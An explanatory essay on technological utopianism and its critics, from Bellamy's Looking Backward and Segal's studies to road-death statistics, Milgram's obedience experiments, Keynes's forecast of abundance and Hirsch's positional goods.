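# Technological Utopianism and Human Fallibility

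## What technological utopianism is

Technological utopianism is the belief that technology can and should bring about an ideal, or nearly ideal, society. The word "utopia", meaning "nowhere", comes from Thomas More's 1516 story about a people who live in harmony and without want. Technological utopians usually intend their visions as forecasts. Tom Stonier, a British writer on information technology, ended a 1983 book with the typical forecast that, just as the industrial economy had eliminated slavery, famine and pestilence, the post-industrial economy would eliminate "authoritarianism, war, and strife". *Reading "All About" Computerization* (Kling, 1994) quotes the passage as an example of technological utopianism. Stonier's premise was already doubtful, since Ethiopia was entering a famine in the year his book came out.

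The usual reply is that people wage war and tyrannize one another for reasons that better communication does not remove. *Utopia, or What is Left of the Future?* recounts the more general criticism that utopians neglect the imperfections of human beings and their institutions, and so their schemes fail when tried.

Utopians blame society's worst ills mainly on conditions outside people, such as scarcity, distance or lack of knowledge, which inventions can change. Their critics mainly blame human fallibility, which is people's lasting tendency to make mistakes, favour themselves and their group, act against their own judgement and seek power over others. If the critics are right, better machines will not remove these ills.

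Howard Segal, a historian at the University of Maine, did much to define technological utopianism. For *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985), he looked for writers who praised technology as the means to an ideal society and also supplied a blueprint of it. He found twenty-five Americans, from John Macnie, who published *The Diothas* in 1883, to Harold Loeb, who published *Life in a Technocracy* in 1933. Segal calls their visions "fundamentally similar" (quoted in VoegelinView's *On Technological Utopianism*). Kling (1990), in an earlier version of *Reading "All About" Computerization*, draws on Segal and adds that the favoured machines change from one era to the next, but the assumption that a society with the right machines will be harmonious and prosperous does not.

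The writers Segal studied complained of crowding, competition, aggression, selfishness and even rudeness, and they felt that individuals had lost control of their families, their communities and technology itself. They expected technical progress to cure all these problems, including bad conduct. In an exchange with Segal in *Communications*, the reviewer Stuart Levine argued that Segal showed too little of the novels for readers to judge his conclusions. Segal replied that he was looking for ideas many Americans shared, which the similarities between the books revealed.

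### Bellamy's Boston

Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) was the second-bestselling novel in nineteenth-century America, after *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, according to the introduction to the Standard Ebooks edition. Its admirers formed "Bellamy clubs". The narrator, Julian West, falls into a mesmeric sleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in the year 2000, and Dr Leete explains the new order to him.

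The machines mostly move goods and sound. A shopper chooses from samples in a neighbourhood store, and a clerk sends the order by pneumatic tube to a central warehouse. Machinery there unrolls the cloth for cutting, and larger tubes carry the parcels back to the districts, so an order can arrive before the shopper gets home. Telephone lines bring live concerts into every bedroom around the clock. According to Leete, an eightieth of the workforce now distributes goods, work that once took an eighth of the population.

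Bellamy's utopia depends more on social organisation than on gadgets. The nation is the only employer. It enlists everyone at twenty-one into an "industrial army", releases them at forty-five and gives each person the same yearly credit. Leete tells West that no amount of mechanical invention could have lifted the nineteenth century out of poverty while private competition wasted people's effort. Bellamy uses the machine above all as a model of organisation, arguing that a great system gives more accurate results than a small business, just as "the machine is truer than the hand". Technology in this tradition therefore has to include administration as well as hardware.

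West supposes that human nature must have changed. "Not at all," says Leete; the conditions of life have changed, "and with them the motives of human action". Greed no longer has an object, because nobody can sell possessions or save up credit from year to year without special reason. A roomful of silver plate would bring its owner only the expense of storing it. Even a bad man could not profit from holding office. Leete says that people still want prizes, but these are now rank and public honour, which go to the diligent.

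Crime has become rare too. Leete attributes nineteen-twentieths of the old offences to unequal possessions, and credits universal education with nearly ending the violent remainder. Boston has no jails, and doctors treat the few offenders in hospitals as cases of "atavism", a throwback to some ancestor. Politics has also shrunk, because most of the old laws concerned property and trade. There are no parties, politicians or state governments, and Congress meets once every five years and passes very few laws. The officials in Washington who direct all production need only "fair abilities", because the system almost runs itself. The President heads these officials and commands the industrial army, whose serving workers cannot vote for him because voting would harm discipline.

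A sceptic would object that Bellamy keeps the love of rank while building a single hierarchy that controls everyone's livelihood. A person who somehow escaped service would have "no possible way to provide for his existence". Bellamy's safeguard is that officials have nothing left to gain except the esteem of their fellows. But Leete, explaining why people used to chase money, says the desire for power was one reason, and that for many it mattered more than comfort. Abolishing money would not obviously remove that desire.

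Credit cards, warehouse delivery and music on demand have all arrived since. According to a reviewer quoted on Syracuse University Press's page for *Technological Utopianism in American Culture*, Segal concludes that society has built the outward features of the technological utopias here and there without encouraging their selflessness and social cohesion. This counts against anyone who expected the technology to bring these virtues with it, but less so against Bellamy, who made them depend on common ownership, which the United States never tried.

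### Four neighbouring ideas

Technological optimism is the looser expectation that inventions will, on balance, keep making life better, and it differs from utopianism by degree. In the 1940s the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined the "memex", a desk that would let a doctor or a lawyer call up any document and follow trails linking it to others. Bush hoped that people who could review their past more completely would be better for it, but he didn't describe a perfect society. Kling still finds something utopian in the passage, because Bush describes the device only at its best, used by people who all want it to work.

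Technological determinism is the claim that machines drive social change. Alvin Toffler's bestseller *The Third Wave* (1980) is an example, describing shifts from farming to industry and from industry to a civilisation of computers. Toffler was optimistic about where this led, but determinism does not imply that the change will be good. In 1986, Abbe Mowshowitz argued just as firmly for a bleaker outcome, in which office computers would spread factory discipline from clerks to professionals.

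A technological fix is a device that reduces a social problem without requiring people to become better or wiser. The physicist Alvin Weinberg made the idea famous in the 1960s. The designer Buckminster Fuller, for example, thought it almost pointless to teach people to drive very cautiously and argued instead for safer cars, which would help even if drivers stayed careless. Segal (2014), in *Techno-Fix Nation*, treats the fix as something close to American national policy, from New Deal projects against rural poverty to handing out laptops in schools, and remarks that these overcame old social barriers "in theory if not always in practice". A person can favour every such fix without expecting them to add up to an ideal society.

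Cyber-utopianism, a term the writer Evgeny Morozov popularized, is the belief that online communication by its nature makes societies freer, more democratic and more peaceful. It is narrower than technological utopianism because it concerns one kind of technology and mainly political benefits. Ronald Reagan expressed an early version in June 1989, when he predicted that "the David of the microchip" would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism.

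### Socialist, Soviet and libertarian forms

Bellamy was a socialist who thought industrial growth would lead painlessly to common ownership. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected more conflict but a similar outcome, with machines creating the conditions for a new society and even a new kind of person.

The Bolsheviks inherited this hope and backed it with state power. The historian Asif Siddiqi calls technological utopianism a "millenarian mantra" of the Soviet Union from its beginnings. He traces it partly to crude Marxism, but more to the wish to turn Russia into a modern power that could compete with the capitalist ones. By the 1930s the slogan was, in Siddiqi's summary, "technology for the masses". According to the historian Paul Josephson, most Soviet enthusiasts assumed that machines have no politics of their own, so the same factory serves the industrialist under capitalism and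 all humanity under socialism. On that view, bad results can only be blamed on a machine's owner.

In the 1990s technological utopianism flourished again on the American West Coast, this time among people who distrusted the state. *Wired*, founded in San Francisco in 1993, was their main magazine, and George Gilder and Kevin Kelly were among their leading writers. They expected digital networks to free individuals from big government and make old hierarchies redundant. The critics Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron called this mixture of counterculture and free-market ideas "the Californian Ideology". John Perry Barlow, who told governments in 1996 that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace, was its best-known advocate.

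Bellamy's planners and Gilder's entrepreneurs would have agreed on almost nothing about property, but both expected politics to largely disappear. The planners thought administration would replace it, and the entrepreneurs thought markets and networks would. According to VoegelinView, a site devoted to the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, the core of technological utopianism is this hope that politics can become a technical problem with a solution.

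The essay finds the objection in Aristotle. Hippodamus, a city planner, had proposed that the state honour useful inventors. Aristotle granted the idea's appeal but thought it unsafe. He argued that an art such as medicine improves when people change it, but a law gets its force from habit and age, so people who grow used to changing laws grow used to disobeying them. On the essay's reading, visible progress in the arts tempts people to think that law can progress in the same way. This explains the temptation well, but it does not show that government can never gain from technique.

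The critics also come from different political camps. VoegelinView argues from classical political philosophy, while William Morris, who wrote *News from Nowhere* as a direct answer to Bellamy, was a socialist who disliked Bellamy's industrial army. Left and right disagree over who should own the machines, but each side is also divided over how much machines can do about human conduct.

### Two genres of writing about computers

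Kling, who studied how organisations use computers in practice, noticed that much supposedly factual writing about computers follows conventions as firm as those of popular fiction. Utopian writers on computers have trouble exploring conflict, just as writers of romantic comedies have trouble exploring boredom.

His small example is office software. In 1989 the journalist Frank Derfler reviewed programs that schedule meetings by reading everyone's electronic calendar. He admitted that even the best of them is useless if people don't keep their calendars current, and he proposed a calendar that pops up over whatever else is on the screen. Jonathan Grudin, looking at the same kind of software, pointed out that managers call the meetings and have secretaries to update their calendars, while professionals without secretaries do extra work so that someone else can schedule meetings with them.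 A better pop-up calendar does not resolve this conflict of interests.

Utopian writers also tend to assume that everyone has the skill and money the system needs. They concede that new technology causes problems, but they offer more technology as the cure. Concern about this habit is old. Francis Bacon, whose *New Atlantis* VoegelinView calls the founding document of technological utopianism, retold the myth of Daedalus, the craftsman whose device led to the birth of the Minotaur. Daedalus then had to build the labyrinth that held it, and finally had to supply the clue to the way out.

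Anti-utopian writers, who present computers as bound to make life worse, leave out the benefits of computers and the ways people resist their harms. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned in 1976 that a newspaper's data bank would eventually destroy history, but did not consider that historians might check it against other sources. Mowshowitz left out professionals with enough standing to refuse dull, closely watched jobs, and those who used computers to make their work more interesting. David Burnham, in *The Rise of the Computer State*, criticised a government system for tracing parents who dodge child support without acknowledging that it had any use.

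Utopian and anti-utopian writing both treat the future as settled once the machine exists. Kling calls this simplification a fatal flaw, though he grants that such books help to explore the limits of the possible. He argues from selected examples, which show what these writers habitually omit but cannot show that a given forecast is false. His argument also separates two kinds of critic who are easy to confuse, since anti-utopians agree with utopians that the machine determines the outcome, while critics who blame human fallibility think that people mostly determine it.

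Technological utopians' views of what society lacks have changed with the technology of the day. Bellamy and his contemporaries thought it lacked material plenty. Their successors commonly argued that ending scarcity would end every major social evil, an argument the philosopher Bernard Gendron has set out. Enthusiasts in the 1990s thought society lacked connection and information, which they expected networks to carry past every censor and border. Others have thought it lacked intelligence, from the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose 1960s project aimed "to augment human intellect" with computers, to people who now place their hopes in AI.

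## What it means to blame human failings or outside forces

Blaming people for society's troubles can mean several things. A driver who misjudges a bend, a smoker who cannot quit, a minister who hands a contract to his brother and a general who seizes power have all failed, but in different ways. A device that would save the driver might mainly help the general. How much technology could improve society depends on which failings cause the harm and how much of it has other causes.

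### Four kinds of failing

Mistaken judgement means getting the facts or the odds wrong, and it contributes to many road crashes. Between 2005 and 2007 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent investigators to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, and its *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) sorts the drivers' last errors into types. The most common, at 41%, were failures to notice something, through distraction or not looking properly. Another 33% were bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap or another car's speed. These also include illegal manoeuvres and driving too fast, so some of these drivers were probably reckless rather than mistaken.

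Weakness of will, which Aristotle called *akrasia*, means acting against one's own better judgement. A man who knows he has drunk too much, thinks he ought to call a taxi and drives home anyway does not lack information. It is hard to say where this failing ends and illness begins. In the Streetsblog interview *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Jennifer Homendy, as chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport disasters, argued that a person who repeatedly drives drunk is in pain and addicted, and that "poor decisions" is the wrong description.

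Partiality means favouring oneself and one's own group. In the early 1970s the social psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted people into groups at random and asked them to divide rewards between members of their own group and members of another. They tended to favour their own, even though the groups were meaningless. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, objects that the set-up kept people from using their normal criteria, such as merit, need and past dealings, and that many may have guessed what the experimenter expected. This is a good reason to doubt that the experiment measures how strong partiality is in ordinary life, but a weaker reason to doubt that partiality exists, since nepotism is familiar outside the laboratory.

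The wish to dominate means wanting power over others for its own sake. A ruler who cancels an election he would lose wants something that greater wealth would not give him. Textbooks long illustrated this failing with the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which student volunteers playing guards became cruel to students playing prisoners. Lönnqvist cites archival work showing that the researchers coached the guards to create fear, boredom and powerlessness, including with blindfolds and strip searches, and then described the cruelty as a natural result of wearing the uniform. In the later BBC Prison Study, nobody coached the guards and coercion did not take hold. So the Stanford experiment is poor evidence that most people want to dominate. But the critics of utopia don't need to show that most people do, because even a few such people can cause enormous harm if they reach high office.

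### Trouble without a failing

Decent people can also make each other worse off or reach a deadlock. Suppose a town needs water, and the only good site for a reservoir is a valley that the same families have farmed for centuries. The residents may all be honest, generous and well informed, yet some care more about a safe water supply and others more about the farms. Engineers can tell them how much water the reservoir would hold, but not how to weigh it against the farms. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that genuine goods conflict in this way, so no society can have all of them in full. If he was right, even perfect people would have to give up something they had reason to value.

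In a coordination problem, by contrast, everyone wants the same outcome. For example, two hospitals could each adopt a new system for sharing patients' records that is useful only if both adopt it. The first number in each cell is hospital A's benefit and the second is hospital B's.

| | B switches | B keeps the old system |
|---|---|---|
| **A switches** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A keeps the old system** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

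Both hospitals do best if both switch. But a manager at A who expects B to stay put will stay put too, because staying is worth 2 to A and switching alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that B switches, then switching is worth 3*p* to A, so A should switch only if *p* is above two-thirds. Selfishness is not the main obstacle, because two managers who cared equally about both hospitals could also stay stuck with the old system. Switching alone would still cut the total benefit from 4 to 2. Their generosity would only lower the threshold for *p* from two-thirds to one-third.

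A phone call and a signed agreement would solve this problem. It is most reasonable to hope that better communication will help in a case like this, and much less reasonable with the reservoir, where a longer conversation might only show the two sides how far apart they are.

### Outside forces, and whether institutions are among them

Outside forces can be natural, material, informational or institutional, and one event can involve all four. When a car slides off an icy bend, the ice is a natural cause. A county's lack of lorries to spread grit would be a material cause, and a lack of warning to the driver would be an informational one. A law that made nobody responsible for keeping the road clear would be an institutional cause.

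Institutions are hard to classify as human failings or outside forces because people make them. Homendy's interviewer mentioned that some road-safety advocates blame humans for 100% of crashes, since engineers, carmakers and policymakers are human too, while others put the figure at zero because they think the causes lie in the system. The two groups disagree about whether a badly designed junction counts as a human failing, not about what happened on the road.

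Utopian claims are hard to judge if we count either all faulty institutions as human failings or none of them. Counting them all makes it trivially true that human failings cause society's ills, because almost everything except natural events such as the weather would then be a human failing. But if we count none, we exclude some of the critics' best evidence, such as officials who take bribes and legislators who write laws for their friends.

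A better test is whether changing the rule alone would change what happens while people's characters stay the same. Seat belt laws pass this test fairly clearly. According to *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 11% of Americans wore belts in 1981 and 68% did in 1997. The rise began after states started to require belts in 1984. Where the law let police stop a car just because someone in it was unbelted, belt use rose to between 1.5 and 4.3 times its earlier level, and death rates fell by 13% to 46%. Public education also helped, but Americans are unlikely to have become several times more prudent by nature in sixteen years. The laws were external to people's dispositions, even though people wrote them.

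A bad institution has causes of its own. Legislators may not have known any better, an industry may have lobbied them, or they may have been waiting for a neighbouring state to act first. Of these, only the lobbying involves partiality, now one step further from the crash. Such causes can be traced back a long way, which is partly why Rousseau could blame institutions for corrupting people while James Madison thought people's faults made institutions necessary.

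### Three strengths of the fallibility thesis

The critics' view that human failings are mainly to blame can be called the fallibility thesis. Its defenders may mean any of three claims.

The weak form is that human failings are always part of the cause. A utopian can accept this easily, since a disease can require both a germ and a weak immune system and still be cured by a drug that kills the germ. The middle form is that failings limit how far inventions and reforms can reduce an ill. The strong form is that failings are the main cause and do not change.

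A critic can easily argue for the weak claim, that greed or folly contributed to a disaster, and then conclude the strong one, that only better people could have prevented it. The inference fails because removing any one necessary cause would have prevented the disaster.

The strong form also cannot explain why one country or decade has more of a problem than another. An unchanging cause can explain why the problem never quite disappears, but differences in how common it is must come from something that varies.

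### American road deaths

NHTSA's investigators named the driver as the "critical reason" in 94% of American crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the surroundings, such as ice or glare, in 2%, with the rest unknown. A 1979 study found that driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents, according to Visual Expert, a consultant's website on human error. The two studies used different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but the driver's share does not seem to have changed much.

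The US traffic death rate fell from 24.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to 3.34 in 1979 and 1.19 in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. Americans drove about sixty times as far in 2024 as in 1921, and about three times as many died in traffic. At the 1921 rate, about 793,000 people would have died in 2024 instead of 39,254.

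Both sets of figures can be right at once. Suppose, as harshly as possible, that a driver's error plays a part in every road death. Then

deaths per mile = errors per mile × chance that an error causes a crash × deaths per crash.

If drivers make exactly as many errors as before but each of the other two terms falls to 22% of its old value, the death rate falls to about 5% of what it was, from 24 to roughly 1.2. Driver error would still contribute to every death, but none of the fall would come from drivers making fewer errors.

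The 94% figure is also weaker evidence against drivers than it looks. NHTSA defined the critical reason as the last failure in the chain of events before the crash, and warned readers not to treat it as the cause or as a finding of fault. Investigators normally recorded only one reason per crash, so they would attribute a tired driver's crash on a badly lit road to the driver alone. They also inspected the cars mostly from the outside, which would miss many mechanical faults.

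Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) complained that officials and companies still cited the figure as a statement of cause. Homendy objected that it was "letting everybody else off the hook", including planners, engineers and regulators. She also disliked promoters of self-driving cars using it to argue that their product would fix the problem. TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reported that she told the Associated Press in January 2022 that the figure was misleading. Within days, NHTSA had removed it from its materials.

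It is only partly clear what changed. CDC credits safer vehicles, better roads and traffic laws, and dates systematic safety work to the 1960s. Congress authorised federal standards for cars and highways in 1966. By then the death rate had already fallen to 5.50, a fall that made up about four-fifths of the total drop since 1921. Paved roads, better brakes and more practised drivers may all have contributed to that earlier fall, but CDC's account doesn't cover it.

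Drivers' conduct has not been constant either. The death rate rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). Cars and roads barely change in two years, so they cannot explain the rise. It is more likely that people drove differently during the pandemic, or that different people were driving. Conduct can therefore vary a good deal even if human nature stays the same.

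The same estimates show large differences between places. In the first quarter of 2026, Massachusetts had 0.49 traffic deaths per 100 million miles and Mississippi had 1.60. Rural roads, higher speeds and longer journeys to hospital are more plausible reasons for the gap than a threefold difference in human fallibility.

The national rate of road deaths has stayed between about 1.0 and 1.4 since 2009, and a defender of the middle form might take this for the limit that human failings impose. But the rate also got slightly worse between 1961 and 1966 before falling for decades, and Massachusetts is already at half the national figure. There may well be a limit above zero, the only number of road deaths the US Department of Transportation has declared acceptable, but the data do not show where it is.

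NASA's *True or False? 94% of Traffic Crashes Are Due to Human Error* (2023), the notice for a lecture Homendy gave that year, describes human error as inevitable and present in everything people do, including automated systems. Yet Homendy told Streetsblog that every crash is preventable. She accepts that people will always make mistakes but thinks designers and regulators can stop those mistakes from killing anyone.

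### Character or situation

Psychologists have their own version of this dispute, about whether bad conduct comes from a person's character or from the situation. They have also found that people tend to favour character too quickly. In an experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, published in 1967, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who knew that the writer had been assigned a side tended to think the writer believed the essay's argument. Lee Ross later named this tendency the fundamental attribution error.

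If people tend to blame a person before they blame circumstances, the fallibility thesis will seem more convincing than it should. Someone looking at a wrecked car, for example, suspects a careless driver more readily than a badly cambered road. But the evidence for such biases is mixed. Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies of a related idea, that people explain their own conduct by circumstances and other people's by character, and found almost no difference on average.

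The most famous evidence for the power of situations comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale. An experimenter told volunteers to give a "learner" an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts, about 500 times the rate that psychiatrists had predicted from a description of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) assembled the results of 21 versions, and the differences between them are at least as interesting as the baseline result.

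| Version of the experiment | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Volunteer reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Baseline: learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
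| Two fellow "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Human nature was presumably much the same in every version, so it cannot explain why the number who continued ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40. Similarly, the situation cannot easily explain why 25 people continued in the baseline version and 15 refused. Some of that difference may come from character, and some from the experimenter, who often improvised beyond the script, or from how strongly each volunteer suspected that the shocks were fake.

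The last row of the table is the most useful for the fallibility thesis. When volunteers could choose the voltage themselves, almost none chose the maximum, so there is little sign of a general wish to hurt or dominate. The other versions show a readiness to defer to someone who seems to be in charge. A critic of utopia can reasonably call this a lasting human failing too, but the harm it does depends on who gives the orders, how close the victim is and whether anybody else objects.

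Milgram thought that people who obey stop feeling responsible for what they do. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) found some support for this. People acting under orders perceived a longer delay between their action and its result than people choosing freely, and some researchers treat a longer perceived delay as a sign of feeling less in control. The measure is indirect, and the experiment was much milder than Milgram's.

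Lönnqvist collects several criticisms of Milgram. Archival work suggests that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience, and that he edited his teaching film to play down resistance. Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real. Obedience was also less common than the headline result implies. By Haslam and colleagues' figures, most volunteers went to the end in only eight of the 21 versions, and 43.6% did so across all of them. A 2025 study in the same tradition, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, likewise notes that a clear majority obeyed in only some of the conditions.

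Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's experiment in full, so they have looked for substitutes. In a 2009 study, Jerry Burger stopped his volunteers at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. He found that 70% were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in a similar version of Milgram's experiment. This suggests that people had not become much less obedient, although nobody can know how many of Burger's volunteers would have reached 450 volts. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) used a computer-generated learner. Volunteers who could see and hear her tended to react as if she were real, although they knew she was not. Participants' doubts about whether the shocks were real may therefore matter less than critics suppose, at least for how distressing people found the experiment.

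Lönnqvist argues more broadly that social psychology has made people look worse than they are. In three introductory textbooks, he found about four times as many pages on conformity, prejudice and aggression as on helping and cooperation. He thinks dramatic findings attract more attention, and that institutions can more easily use findings about people's defects because they justify training and supervision. He grants that the point about institutions is an interpretation. Three books are also a small sample, and counting conformity as purely negative is debatable. In Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors gave obviously wrong answers about the length of a line, volunteers still answered independently about 68% of the time.

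Lönnqvist does not deny that situations matter and can bring out the worst in people. In Muzafer Sherif's Robbers Cave study, researchers divided boys at a summer camp into two groups that competed for prizes, and the groups became hostile. The archives show that the researchers provoked much of the hostility by destroying property and blaming the other group, and that boys at an earlier camp had resisted being turned against each other. Even so, Lönnqvist accepts that competition for scarce resources can set groups at odds. A technological utopian can therefore reasonably hope that people might get on much better if there were enough of everything.

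## Whether abundance would end social ills

Bernard Gendron set out the most ambitious form of this hope in *Technology and the Human Condition* (1977). He reconstructed the utopian argument as four premises:

1. Technology is going through a post-industrial revolution.
2. In the post-industrial age, technological growth will at least continue.
3. This growth will end economic scarcity.
4. Ending economic scarcity will end every major social evil.

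If all four are true, technology will end every major social evil. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise.

A post-industrial revolution would be a break with the factory economy. The sociologist Daniel Bell, for example, expected an economy of services in which knowledge would be a greater source of power than property. The argument barely depends on such a revolution, since ordinary industrial growth might also end scarcity, though later.

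Growth can continue only if energy and raw materials hold out or inventors find substitutes. In the 1970s the Club of Rome, a group of scientists and economists, warned that these resources would not hold out. About twenty-five years later the policy consultant Donald Hirsch, in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, judged that those limits had mattered less than predicted because people had learned to use materials more efficiently. He thought the side effects of using these materials, above all global warming, had become the bigger constraint.

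For growth to end scarcity, output has to rise faster than people's wants, and it has to reach everyone. Thomas Malthus disputed the first condition in 1798, arguing against William Godwin that population would outgrow food. Modern critics more often say that wants grow with wealth, because people come to see former luxuries as necessities.

The last premise is by far the strongest, because it requires scarcity to be a necessary cause of every major evil, including war and tyranny. It is not enough for scarcity to cause some instances of each. Hunger drives some people to steal, but embezzlers are rarely hungry, so feeding everyone would reduce theft without ending it.

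Gendron does not seem to have accepted the argument as it stands. Ian Barbour, in *Views of Technology*, a chapter of his Gifford Lectures, reports that Gendron thought Soviet workers were as alienated as American workers, and militarism and pollution as rampant in the Soviet Union as in the United States. Gendron blamed the small group in the Communist Party that controlled production, and maintained that technology would be humane under a truly democratic socialism. In his view, the outcome depended on who controls the machines as well as on how much they produce. He still traced the evils to an institution that people could replace, so he did not concede the fallibility thesis.

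### What growth has already cured

The best evidence for the utopians is how much wealth and technology have already improved people's lives. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes estimated that ordinary people's standard of life had at most doubled, even in the best periods, in the four thousand years before 1700. Famine, plague and war kept interrupting progress. He estimated that the average in Europe and the United States had since risen about fourfold, despite much larger populations.

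People also live much longer. Barbour wrote in the early 1990s that the average life span in industrial nations had more than doubled in a century, and credited drugs, medical care, sanitation and nutrition. Much of a gain like this comes from saving children. Suppose a third of babies die in their first year and everyone else lives to sixty. The average life span is then about forty. If doctors and engineers save all the babies, the average rises to sixty, although adults live no longer than before.

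According to Barbour, the living standard of low-income families in industrial societies had doubled in a generation, but their incomes relative to other people's had changed little.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve while there is enough food in the country, because they have lost the means to buy it. His best-known case was Bengal in 1943. If he was right, ending famine takes not only good harvests but also wages, relief and a government that cares whether people starve. Still, technology has made ending famine far easier, so it is wrong to say that inventions never remove serious ills.

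Hunger and infant death are unusually easy for abundance to reduce, because feeding one family does not make another hungrier, and vaccinating one child often protects others nearby. War fits this pattern less well. Germany was among the world's most industrialised countries when it went to war in 1914 and again in 1939. Rich democracies have seldom fought each other since, but many of them have also been allies and trading partners, so it is hard to say how much of this peace is due to wealth.

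### Keynes and the need to feel superior

Keynes wrote his essay during the Depression to persuade readers that their troubles were temporary. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. This requires less annual growth than it seems to, about 1.4% for a fourfold rise and 2.1% for an eightfold one.

Keynes divided human needs into two classes. We feel absolute needs, such as food and warmth, whatever our neighbours have. We feel relative needs only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". Growth could satisfy the absolute needs, perhaps sooner than people expected. Relative needs might be insatiable, because as the general level rises, anyone who wants to stand above it has to climb higher.

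Keynes concluded that humanity was solving its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. He expected a fifteen-hour working week, mainly to keep people contented. He also expected morals to change, so that society would treat the love of money for its own sake as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity". Some people would still chase wealth blindly, but others would have no reason to applaud them.

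Average incomes in Britain and the United States have since risen by amounts within the range Keynes forecast. His forecast about leisure was much less accurate. The economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, calls it "far off the mark". Relative needs may be part of the reason, since a person who wants to keep up with colleagues cannot safely work half as much as they do. Absolute needs have also expanded to include medical treatments that nobody could buy in 1930, and many people like their jobs. The failed forecast does not show which of these reasons mattered most.

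Keynes was less of a utopian than his forecast makes him seem. He dreaded the effect of leisure on people trained "to strive and not to enjoy", and thought that most of the idle rich, who already had leisure, had failed disastrously to find a good use for it. He also thought that the speed at which humanity reached "economic bliss" would depend on its power to control population, its determination to avoid wars and civil conflict, its willingness to trust science in scientific matters, and its rate of saving. Keynes therefore treated peace as a condition for reaching abundance soon, whereas the argument Gendron reconstructed treats peace as a result of abundance.

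### Ten houses with a view

Fred Hirsch, a former financial editor of *The Economist*, developed the idea of relative needs in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He contrasted the material economy, whose output can keep growing, with the positional economy, which covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are either "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or spoiled by crowding. The value of a positional good depends on others having less of it. Top jobs and quiet beaches are examples. The encyclopedia entry *positional economy* notes that higher productivity cannot make everyone president of the company.

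Suppose a town has a hundred families and ten houses with a view of the sea. Each family will pay up to a quarter of its income in rent for one of them. The tenth-richest family earns £100,000 a year and the eleventh earns £96,000. The eleventh will bid up to £24,000, so the ten richest families get the houses by paying slightly more than that.

If every income now doubles, the eleventh family will bid £48,000, the rent will rise to just above that, and the same ten families will stay where they are. Because the rent is about a quarter of the eleventh family's income, multiplying every income by the same factor multiplies the rent by that factor too, and leaves the order of the bids unchanged. If the price of bread has stayed the same, all hundred families can buy twice as much of it, but the other ninety still live no closer to the sea.

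The competition can also waste effort. Suppose that, before the doubling, the eleventh family works longer hours and raises its income by a tenth, to £105,600. It can now outbid the tenth family, which responds by working longer too and raises its income to £110,000. The tenth family keeps its house but pays a rent of about £26,400. Both families have given up leisure, and the same family still has the view. The Harvard Crimson (1977), reviewing Hirsch's book, compared this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does the same.

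This example doesn't depend on envy, since the families may simply like looking at the sea. Keynes's relative needs are a wish to feel superior, which is a human failing, but Hirsch's positional goods also include things that modest people would compete for. John Nye makes a similar point in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality* about good locations in cities, which bring prestige but are also close to work, and that matters even to people who don't care about prestige. As with the reservoir, a conflict would remain even if everyone were decent.

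The economist Nye disagrees with Hirsch that competition for the best addresses is wasteful. He sees their rising price as a "curious sort of natural taxation", in which the rich work harder and pay more for houses they would have had anyway, while their investments benefit everyone else. This is partly convincing, but the extra money goes to the owners of those houses, who are not usually poor. The higher prices would work more like a tax if the town taxed the land.

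Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are limited but thinks Hirsch draws needlessly gloomy conclusions from this. The criticism has considerable merit. A new railway line can bring another stretch of coast within reach and create ten more houses with a view. People can also compete in many different areas, so a mediocre earner may be the best singer in the choir. Education is only partly positional. Donald Hirsch points out that a better-educated workforce can make everyone more prosperous, even though a degree also helps its holder get ahead of other applicants. He gives the example of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which put its course materials online for free but stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. More people could use the lectures, but MIT did not gain more student places as a result.

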